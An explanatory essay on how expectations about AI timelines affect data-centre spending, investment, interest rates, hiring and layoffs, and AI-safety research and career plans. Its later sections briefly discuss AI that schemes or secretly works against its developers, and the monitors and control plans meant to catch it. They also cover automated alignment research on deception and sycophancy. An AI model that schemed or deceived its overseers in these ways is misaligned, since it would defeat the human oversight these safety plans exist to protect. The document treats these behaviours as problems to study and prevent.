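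OpenAI has bet on much more revenue than Anthropic has, although the terms of its deals are unclear and it may not have to buy everything it announced. Yet OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher, March 2028, is later than Anthropic's date for comparable systems. This suggests that appetite for risk and access to money affect orders for computing power at least as much as timelines do.

The same is true of the technology companies that own most of the data centres. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, lists their planned capital spending for 2026 as $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. All three have large profits from shopping, advertising or cloud services, so a forecast that was off by a year would hurt but not bankrupt them.

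Some suppliers also share the AI developers' risk. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has a similar arrangement, and the chip suppliers AMD and Broadcom joined a $26 billion share purchase alongside Anthropic's stock market listing. Such an investment may show only that a supplier wants its customer to be able to pay.

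### What venture investors say they will fund

Venture capital firms have more freedom than data-centre buyers because they make many small bets and expect most to fail. At the start of 2026, Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* declared that AGI had arrived, defining it as "the ability to figure things out". The firm meant agents that can work for a long time, notice their mistakes and change direction. Its example was an agent that found one promising job candidate in 31 minutes by searching conference talks and social media.

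The essay's forecast is much less dramatic than its title. Sequoia assumed that agents could reliably do tasks of about 30 minutes, and that this length doubled every seven months. At that rate, they would manage a full day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. Although Sequoia announced AGI in 2026, it didn't expect an agent that could be left with a one-year project until 2034, so by that measure its timelines were not short. Progress has since been faster than it assumed. Its assumptions implied about 45 minutes by May, when METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours, though Sequoia didn't define "reliably" as a particular success rate.

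In its essay, Sequoia advised founders to build agents that do a whole job and to charge for the results, much as Blank and Gil recommend. It told them that what they had planned for 2030 was now possible in 2026. Sequoia makes money when founders start ambitious companies and other investors value them highly, and it has backed some of the companies the essay praises, including Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. The essay does not cover how expected automation should change the price of a startup's shares or how long to hold them.

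Investors on a panel at the HumanX conference in April 2026 were more concerned with practical changes. They said faster product development and changes in hiring were making them reconsider how they fund startups, Axios reported. A team that needs half as many people needs less money before it has something to sell, so investors can more easily commit their money in stages. Staged funding makes sense with today's tools, even for investors who have no view on how capable AI will be by 2028.

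Short timelines should have a much larger effect on price. Suppose a startup will pay its investors back in eight years, but only if automation hasn't destroyed its business by then. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that it survives that long is 67% if the median date for automation is fourteen years away, and 16% if it is three years away. An investor who switched from the longer median to the shorter one should cut their price by about three-quarters. They could also look for companies that automation would make more valuable, or for companies that will pay back within two years, for which the cut is only about 30%.

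Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that chips and electricity would run short before then. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, which by 2025 managed more than $1.5 billion and had invested heavily in companies that could benefit from the shortage. A hedge fund can sell listed shares within days, so it doesn't need the companies it invests in to survive for years. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the forecast, because it attracts clients to the fund. Large profits would be poor evidence that he was right about 2027, since chip and power companies do well whenever AI developers spend heavily, whether or not the spending leads to AGI.

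Other investors have reduced their holdings in AI infrastructure. Brad Gerstner's firm Altimeter is one of them, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Gerstner has called Anthropic's shares one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. Altimeter was an early investor in Anthropic, so he stood to gain if the public agreed with him.

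### Interest rates as a forecast

Public statements by investors are hard to separate from their interests, so some economists look at prices instead. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if markets expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer more interest to attract savings. In the standard model,

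r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures impatience, including the yearly chance of not surviving, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

Nobody is sure, so the rate on a long bond depends on how much people would value its payout in each possible future. If θ is 1 and G is the factor by which consumption grows over the bond's T years, then

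r = ρ − ln(average of 1/G) / T

If there is a 20% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year halfway through the term of a ten-year bond, the real rate rises from 3% to about 4.6%. A 50% chance raises it to 7.7%. A 20% chance that everyone dies within the ten years, with no boom, raises it to about 5.2%. Because good and bad outcomes both push the rate up, an observer doesn't have to know which one investors expect.

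Chow and his co-authors found that real interest rates tended to be higher in countries where forecasters expected faster growth. Because long-term real rates in rich countries were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. Anyone who disagreed could borrow at a fixed rate or bet against long-term bonds. In the example, someone who believes in the 20% chance of a boom should value the ten-year bond about 15% below its price in a market that ignores that chance.

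*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors now expected slower growth in consumption or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely than before. The study covers a small number of releases, and a release can disappoint investors who had expected more.

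Interest rates might stay low even if investors did expect AI to transform the economy. The formula describes a typical person who shares in the growth. A bondholder who expects AI's owners to take most of the gains, and who fears losing a salary, has good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. In Maresca's model, however, rates rise because households compete to own the AI, so unequal gains could push rates either way. New goods could also keep rates low. If AI makes it possible to buy twenty more years of healthy life, people may value money more in the future than they do now, however rich they are.

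The bet against bonds is also unattractive to the people most likely to make it. It pays off only when other investors change their minds, which may happen shortly before AGI or never, and anyone making the bet has to cover losses until then. Someone who expects extinction can gain from borrowing and spending now, but a profit just before extinction is worthless to them. A small group with short timelines can therefore be right for years without affecting the price of government debt.

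Rising interest rates would also be ambiguous. More government borrowing can raise them, and so can the heavy borrowing that AI developers now do to build data centres, whether or not the data centres prove useful. Interest rates are probably good evidence that most large investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within a few years, but they tell us little about whether those investors are right.

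### Share prices

Anthropic's listing on 19 November put a more direct price on expectations about AI. Its shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.8 trillion counting every promised share, The Paypers reports. If Anthropic has $500 billion in revenue in 2029, keeps a quarter of it as profit and is then worth 20 times that profit, it would be worth about $1.6 trillion today at a required return of 15% a year. On these assumptions, buyers at the closing price needed revenue to grow at least sixfold in three years. That is extraordinary growth for a company of this size, but far less than it would see if its AI did most of the world's desk work.

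The valuation investors considered fair had also fallen during the autumn. Prospective buyers spoke of up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. In the same weeks, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Investors apparently worried more about the cost of computing and a possible bubble than about when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

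In early February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, LegalZoom and other sellers of software and data fell steeply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal and other office work. Many commentators concluded that investors now expected AI to replace these companies' products.

A steep fall in a company's price doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect AI to replace its business soon, however. If investors want a return of 8% and expect profits to grow 3% a year forever, a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit. Add a 2% chance each year that AI destroys the business, and it is worth about 14 times its profit, a fall of 29%. At that rate, the business has a 50% chance of being destroyed within 35 years. If it had a 50% chance of being destroyed within three years, the company would be worth less than four times its profit, a fall of more than 80%. Investors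 could also have cut the price by 29% without any date for automation in mind, because they expected cheaper competitors to reduce profits by that much.

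## Hiring and layoffs made in expectation of automation

A company acting on an AI timeline may lay off an engineer now, or leave the job empty when the engineer quits, because it expects AI to do the work next year. To an outsider, it looks the same as two kinds of company that aren't acting on a timeline: one whose AI already does the work, and one that has to save money because sales are weak but blames AI because that sounds better. Sam Altman calls blaming AI in this way "AI washing". He said in February 2026 that it explains some layoffs, while AI really is displacing workers in others, as Angelo (2026) reports in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*.

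Microsoft and Meta have given another reason for cutting staff, which is to free up cash while they spend heavily on AI. Such a company is betting that AI will make money, but it doesn't necessarily expect AI to do the work of the people it dismissed. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts American layoffs by the reason employers give, combines all of these motives in its count of layoffs attributed to AI. It counted 49,135 in the first four months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

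### What executives say about their own cuts

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. They concluded in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026) that companies were reducing headcount because of what AI might soon do. According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% of the executives reported low or moderate reductions in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they were actually using.

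The Return on AI Institute's press release *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) exaggerates the gap. The thirty comes from dividing 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes small cuts and the 2% only large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives a factor of about ten. The report, as quoted in HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, also counts "actual or planned" reductions. Davenport and Srinivasan founded the institute, which advises companies on getting value from AI, so they benefit if employers worry about having moved too early. A factor of ten is still large, but executives who have publicly blamed AI for a layoff may give the same explanation in a survey, so some of the anticipatory cuts could be AI washing.

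The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue to check whether companies that earned more from AI also cut more jobs. Among those that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, Angelo writes, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns were high, low or negative. If companies waited for AI to do the work before cutting jobs, those with good returns should have cut more often. The result is consistent with cuts made in expectation of automation, but equally consistent with AI washing. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the study, said the cuts were mostly small and one-time, which suggests that companies were experimenting.

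Other surveys found far fewer cuts. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 14% of respondents at organizations using AI said it had contributed to a decline in total employment over the past year. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which more than 90% of firms reported no measurable effect on employment. Differences in the questions explain much of the disagreement. A company that closes a support team because of AI and hires as many salespeople has made an AI-related cut without shrinking. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence of how many companies have made cuts than of how many jobs have been lost.

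Employers' expectations can also be checked directly, because McKinsey surveyed a similar group the year before. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Even so, the share expecting a decline in the coming year has risen to 39%, and about two-thirds of that group expect a cut of 3–10%. If this year's respondents overestimate by the same proportion as last year's, about 17% will report a decline in 2027.

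### How much automation employers expect

An employer can cut jobs in expectation of AI without having short timelines. The most detailed evidence on what employers expect comes from a survey that Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks ran in late 2025. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 734 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives. Half wrote that AI would replace no roles at their company, 6% were unsure, and 44% named some work that it would replace.

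Companies with at least 500 workers reported that AI had hardly changed their total employment in 2025, but they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% in 2026. Smaller companies expected a slight increase. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the whole American economy and calculated an expected loss of 501,836 jobs in 2026 (95% confidence interval: about 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of all jobs. More than half of the expected loss is in high-skill services.

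Fortune (2026) compared this number with the 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and called it a ninefold increase. But the survey's number also includes jobs that companies never fill, while the 55,000 includes only layoffs. A fairer comparison is with a Goldman Sachs estimate, cited in Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, that AI slowed American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year. That comes to about 192,000 jobs over the year and also includes slower hiring. The effect that finance chiefs expected is between two and three times as large as this estimate.

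The finance chiefs surveyed did not expect most of the job losses to fall on engineers. They said which work they thought AI would replace and which it would enhance, and Baslandze and colleagues divided the mentions of replacement by the mentions of enhancement for each occupation. The ratio was 2.0 for office and administrative support, 0.6 for computing jobs such as software development, and 0.1 for architecture and other kinds of engineering. HR Dive reports that finance chiefs expected the share of technical staff, including engineers and data scientists, to rise by 1.35 percentage points by 2028. A finance chief who thought AI would probably automate most engineering by then should have expected the share to fall.

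Employers give similar answers about the longer term. In the World Economic Forum's newest survey, published in December 2026, they expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace 18 million by 2032, according to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). They expect 22% fewer web developers and 16% fewer software testers. Those losses would be serious for the people affected, but most jobs in both occupations would remain. Employers also expect the number of full-stack engineers, who build whole applications, to grow fast.

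More alarming survey results are often compatible with these modest ones. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expect AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. A chief executive who expects to lose ten jobs out of 10,000 would be among the 99%. So although many employers are acting on an expected improvement in AI, very few seem to be planning for anything like the Automated Coder.

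### The missing young workers

Payroll records don't depend on executives reporting their motives accurately. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The estimated gap for young workers was 13% in the summer of 2025 and 16% three months later.

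Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Work Forward reports that two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that half of the apparent losses had occurred by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They thought it implausible that companies across the economy could have redesigned their work around AI so quickly.

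That objection is strong against the claim that AI had already taken over the work, but weaker against the claim that companies cut hiring because they expected it to. A company needs months or years to redesign its work, but it can stop hiring almost immediately if its managers become convinced that junior staff will soon be unnecessary. But few managers can have believed this by mid-2023, and American interest rates had been rising steeply since the previous year, which could also have reduced hiring.

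Harvard researchers compared companies that adopted generative AI with other companies, using résumés and job advertisements that cover about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. The Standard reports that junior employment at the adopters fell by about 9% relative to the other companies within six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. The comparison controls for influences that affected both groups equally, but not for differences between early adopters and other companies. For example, if early adopters had hired too many juniors in 2021, their junior employment would have fallen more than other companies' even without AI.

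Large technology companies hired 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, compared with 25% fewer people overall and 11% fewer engineers, SignalFire found, according to IT Brew. Asher Bantock of SignalFire says engineering hiring fell less because most companies have a backlog of work, so engineers have more to do when they become more productive. But the share of engineers who specialize in user interfaces fell by about a quarter between early 2022 and early 2026, because AI lets other engineers do that work.

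*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives the widest measure of the shortfall. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, about 4.5% below the 33.4 million the trend predicts. Irwin and Brown think this is mostly because companies hired fewer people, not because they laid people off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. They warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

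### Why the data can't isolate belief

Short timelines, higher interest rates and better AI tools all reduce the value of hiring a graduate, and they do so in much the same way. Suppose that for two years a graduate costs a company $30,000 a year more than their work is worth, because other engineers have to train them. After that, they bring in $30,000 a year more than they cost. The arrangement ends when automation arrives or the graduate leaves, and the chance of leaving is 10% a year. If a is the sum of the discount rate, the hazard rate of automation and the hazard rate of leaving, the hire is worth

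value = 30,000 × (2e^(−2a) − 1) / a

| Situation | Value of hiring the graduate |
|---|---|
| Automation has a fourteen-year median, discount rate 5% | $51,000 |
| The employer's median falls to three years | −$5,000 |
| Fourteen-year median, but the discount rate rises to 8% | $34,000 |
| Fourteen-year median, but training costs $50,000 a year | $18,000 |

The last row represents what AI can do today. Junior engineers used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple tasks. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, the employer recovers less of that cost. That change alone removes almost two-thirds of the hire's value, even if the employer expects automation to be far away. Whatever the result of this calculation, a company that hired too many people in 2021 may have no vacancy to fill.

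Falling junior employment alongside steady senior employment could result from short AI timelines, expensive borrowing, or AI that does beginners' work. Each can discourage a company from hiring junior engineers, but none gives it much reason to dismiss an experienced engineer who already brings in more money than they cost. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to compare employers with similar finances and tools but different AI timelines, and payroll records and job advertisements don't show when managers expect automation.

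The timing is some evidence that higher interest rates alone don't explain the fall in entry-level hiring. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with no more than a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in both 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Most of the rise in interest rates had happened by 2023, when the share was still 15%. SignalFire's figures give the same result, since a 25% fall in all hiring and a 65% fall in graduate hiring would reduce a 15% share to 7%. These companies seem to have become less willing to hire beginners after 2023, which could be because of better coding tools, a belief that even better ones were coming, or a delayed reaction to higher rates.

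### Salesforce and Klarna

At the end of 2024 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, announced that the company would hire no more software engineers in 2025. He attributed the pause to productivity gains of more than 30% that he said AI had already produced. The company still planned to hire 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople. In September 2025 Benioff said that AI agents had allowed Salesforce to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that some of the displaced workers had moved to other jobs.

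Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so when it says it needs fewer people because of AI, it is also advertising its product. Work Forward argues that large technology companies in general have a similar motive, because they have spent billions on AI and need to show that it saves money, most obviously by reducing their own need for staff.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring outside engineering in late 2023. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI would let it manage with fewer people. A few months later the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A freeze can shrink a company quickly without layoffs. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, more than a third are gone after two years. Klarna went from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,400 at the end of 2024.

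In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of customer service, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It still expected AI to replace departing staff in other departments, although many people took the recruitment as a reversal of the whole policy. The total workforce kept shrinking, to about 2,900 by that November. Klarna had also laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, when generative AI was unlikely to be the reason.

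Neither company dismissed its engineers because it expected an Automated Coder, and Klarna exempted engineers from its hiring freeze.

Surveys suggest that employers often rehire after such cuts, though their estimates vary. Research by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, found that 32% of organizations that cut jobs in the hope of AI savings later had to rehire, according to HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. HRD cites a survey by Careerminds in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25–50% of the jobs they cut, and another 35.6% for more than half. Rehiring is evidence that a cut went too far, but it doesn't show that the employer was wrong about automation, since a company might also rehire because sales recovered.

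### Is it sensible to cut early?

An employer that firmly believes in short timelines still has little reason to dismiss productive people before AI can do their work. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and does work worth $260,000, and the company is certain that AI will do the same work for $20,000 a year starting next year. If the company dismisses the engineer now, it loses $60,000, and it would get the later savings even if it waited. If it is unsure whether the AI will arrive, it has even more reason to wait, because it might otherwise have to pay to rehire.

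Some employers may have reason to lay off staff before the technology is ready. In countries where dismissals take many months or require large payments, an employer may have to start early. A company may need the cash now to pay for the AI. Some managers also think that people redesign their work only when there are too few of them to do it the old way. The many executives who report anticipatory layoffs may have had one of these reasons, or may have wanted to cut costs anyway. A hiring freeze avoids most of the drawbacks of a layoff, because the company pays no severance and can end the freeze if AI disappoints. So an employer with short timelines has a good reason to stop training beginners and a fairly good one not to replace people who leave, but only a weak reason to lay off experienced staff.

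Pressure from investors is another possible motive. Mark Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). Managers who had spent heavily on AI needed to show a return, and the quickest way was to cut staff. Some companies laid people off before investing, to free up the money. Yet the average change in share price after an AI-related layoff was close to zero. Shares in Block, a financial technology company, jumped after such an announcement, but in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or negligible.

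Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, also thinks that early cuts make AI less useful. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that employees' attitudes to AI became sharply more negative after their company announced AI-related layoffs. Staff who fear that AI will replace them have little reason to help their employer adopt it. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive, but this is a correlation, and a badly run company could easily have both low productivity and employees who distrust its plans.

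Companies that save money by not hiring junior developers can end up short of experienced ones later. Eric Lauer, who runs the gift platform Giftory, told AFP that he wants mid-career developers who can direct AI tools and already know how the work fits together. A premium AI subscription costs him about $200 a month per employee, while the average salary is $100,000 a year. But his mid-career developers learned their skills in junior jobs, which he no longer wants to offer. For this reason, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, has called replacing junior developers with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard."

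A similar problem has already appeared in medical coding, the work of translating patients' records into standard billing codes. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation that includes interviews with hospital coders and their managers, reports that AI had automated the simpler tasks on which new coders used to learn, while potentially increasing demand for experts. Software may be different if beginners can learn from AI faster than they once learned from simple tasks.

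How much an employer should worry about a future shortage of senior engineers depends on its AI timeline. If it takes eight years to become a senior engineer, hiring fewer graduates in 2026 will mean fewer senior engineers in 2034. Automation will probably come before then if the median forecast is three years away, but probably not if it is fourteen. An employer confident of short timelines can therefore dismiss the problem. Other employers should worry about it, but each has little reason to train beginners itself, because a trained engineer can leave for a competitor that paid nothing for the training.

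Tom's Hardware reports that in a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, the share of companies planning to reduce junior roles rose from 17% to 43% in a year. Over the same period, the share of chief executives who said it was too early to judge AI's return also rose, from 41% to 53%, so many of these plans are probably based on what companies expect AI to do. Companies with better returns were somewhat more likely than the others to shift towards junior staff, possibly because young people who know the tools are useful in a company that has reorganized around those tools.

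Students seem to have noticed the change. The Standard reports that computer science enrolment has fallen 6% across the University of California and is down at two-thirds of American computing programmes. If companies want more beginners in five years, they may have fewer to choose from.

LEAP's panel does not expect such a recovery. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that people with up to a year's experience would still make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2030, and 7.8% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 10% by 2040, well below the 15% of 2019 and 2023. Some panellists thought companies would use AI and outside contractors in place of junior staff, while others cited the state of the economy. A share near 7% would not mean that AI had eliminated beginners' jobs or that a shortage of senior engineers had forced companies to train people again. The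 share also doesn't measure the number of jobs, since 7% of a much smaller intake would be far fewer people.

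## What researchers work on and how they plan careers

Researchers can often act on an AI timeline sooner than employers, because many choose their own problems. A researcher who expects AI to do most research by 2029 has reason to favour projects that will be useful within a year or two over slow foundational ones, and to postpone work that AI will soon do cheaply. People in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI, have written about this reasoning in the most detail. Much of their work is useful only if they finish it before the systems they worry about arrive.

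### Research with a deadline

Suppose a safety team can spend one year building a monitor that catches misbehaving AI agents, or eight years developing a theory of how AI systems come to have goals. The theory would be three times as valuable, but either project is worthless if dangerous AI arrives before it is finished. If the median forecast for dangerous AI is fourteen years away, the team has a 95% chance of finishing the monitor in time and a 67% chance of finishing the theory, so the theory is worth about twice as much on average. If the median is three years away, the chances fall to 79% and 16%, and the monitor is worth 1.7 times as much as the theory on average.

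That result depends heavily on the assumption that unfinished work is worthless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes this, because a later AI might continue the work. If unfinished work kept just 14% of its value, the two projects would tie even with the three-year median. It's hard to say whether it would keep that much, since an AI able to finish the theory might also have been able to work out the first half in an afternoon. The human work seems more likely to keep its value if it helps people decide which question to give the AI or recognize a wrong answer.

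The theory is also useful if the date turns out to be later than expected, and many forecasts give late dates more probability than this simple calculation does. A field can have some people prepare for 2028 and others for 2040, though one team can't prepare well for both.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, wrote one of the first public plans for short timelines, *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and found existing plans inadequate for that. His two minimum goals were to prevent anyone from stealing the models and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers.

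His first priorities were for developers to keep models reasoning in text that people can read and trust, monitor them better, and learn to get useful work safely even from an AI that might be disloyal. His second layer included interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and methods for supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. Researchers would keep this work going and prepare to speed it up once AI could do research at a human level. He thought this slower work mattered, but that much of it could wait for better tools.

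An agenda depends on how hard researchers think it is to make AI safe, as well as on their timelines. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lays out what an imaginary AI company called Magma should do if AI R&D automation is at most three years away and vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year. Magma doesn't know how hard it is to make such systems safe. If it were sure that this was very hard, trying to stop AI development immediately would look much more attractive, even on the same timeline.

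One reader pointed out that *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes governments will not react in time. The plan therefore leaves out work that could make the American government more likely to step in, or to do something useful if it did. The reader considered the assumption reasonable, but it looks weaker now that the leading laboratories have called for a joint slowdown, which would probably need government help.

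### Career advice and the doctorate

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping AGI go well and do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old advice online and invited others to fill the gaps, for example by starting a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. If AGI turns out to be decades away, the main drawback of the shift will be thinner advice in those fields.

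80,000 Hours cited four sources for the claim that AGI could plausibly arrive within several years: the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models, the views of insiders at AI companies, and a review of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis. Together these are weaker evidence than they seem, because Metaculus forecasters read the same analyses and listen to the same insiders. 80,000 Hours' second reason, which someone who expects AGI in 2040 could also accept, was that people could still influence AGI before governments settled on laws and norms.

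80,000 Hours did not tell everybody to work on AI, and its advice to individuals allows for several possible AGI dates. In a 2026 interview with the organization, its co-founder Benjamin Todd considered scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A senior official can influence AI policy now, whereas a new graduate has little influence yet and may have much more in ten years. It can therefore make sense for the graduate to prepare for a later date, even if they think an earlier one is more likely. Forethought also wants people to consider what they are unusually well placed to do, as well as when advanced AI might arrive.

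People in AI safety have argued for years about whether a doctorate is worth doing if timelines are short. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that three to seven years is a long time in that case, and that machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* counters that students can leave if something more urgent comes up, though leaving may upset their supervisor and make supervisors warier of future applicants interested in safety.

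The two sides disagree partly about what students accomplish before they graduate. Let S be the chance that AI hasn't taken over the work by the end of the doctorate, and f the usefulness of the student's research in the meantime, compared with what the same person would do in a job. With a constant hazard rate, the doctorate is worth more on average if it multiplies later productivity by more than

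(1 − f × (1 − S)) / S

For a five-year doctorate, this gives:

| Median | No useful research during the doctorate | Half as useful as a job | 80% as useful as a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.17x | 2.09x | 1.43x |
| 10 years | 1.41x | 1.21x | 1.08x |
| 14 years | 1.28x | 1.14x | 1.06x |

With a median timeline of three years, a student who did nothing useful for five years would have to become more than three times as productive afterwards to make up for it. A student whose research was nearly as useful as a job would need to become only 43% more productive. The option to leave early strengthens the case for starting, but the formula ignores it.

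One commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argued that someone who thinks AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years should absolutely not spend five years training, because AI could also arrive in one year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. The table supports the second commenter if five years of training would raise later productivity by more than 41%.

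*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* puts more weight on personal fit, because a doctorate can be extremely hard on people intellectually and emotionally. But it concedes that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up today's best models, which academics have more trouble working on than company researchers do. S and f are therefore likely to be low together, which gives people with the shortest timelines two reasons to avoid a doctorate.

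Some applicants reason that they could achieve almost nothing if advanced AI arrived within two years, so they might as well plan for it arriving later. That may be true of research, which takes years to learn, but it is less clear for policy work or public outreach, where a capable beginner can be useful within months.

### Handing the research to AI

Most plans for short timelines rely on AI to do much of the safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult research, and that people will need the results very fast if AI improves quickly. Human researchers are slow and there aren't many of them, so he wants AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, but faster.

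*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how developers would automate alignment research. They would build research agents that are not scheming and use them to gather evidence that the next generation of AI is safe, automating a little more of the research with each generation. Once the agents outperformed humans at every relevant task, the developers would give them the main responsibility for the research.

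Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic tested something like an early step of this plan in August 2026. They asked Claude to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Claude found a fix for each without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests Claude had not used during its search, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

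Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than Claude's. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. Starting from the humans' ideas did not improve Claude's results. Eight hours is very little time for a person to do research, and Claude could keep testing one method after another. But the comparison is still relevant because the plan depends on that kind of speed.

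All ten failures came with a benchmark, so somebody had already noticed the problem and decided how to measure it. AI seems much weaker at deciding what to investigate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly for 60% of 92 pairs, and other leading models scored as low as 41%. They estimated that an experienced researcher would score 77%.

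Someone guessing at random would score 60% or better about one time in 25. Since Baig and colleagues tested several models and this was the highest score, luck may account for some of it. The test's 92 pairs are too few to detect small differences between models.

The test's answer key is also not very reliable. The researchers' first judgements agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Talking through disagreements and keeping only confident judgements raised this to 68%. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little computing and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see whose favourites worked, so *TASTE* measures how well models predict experts' fairly quick opinions.

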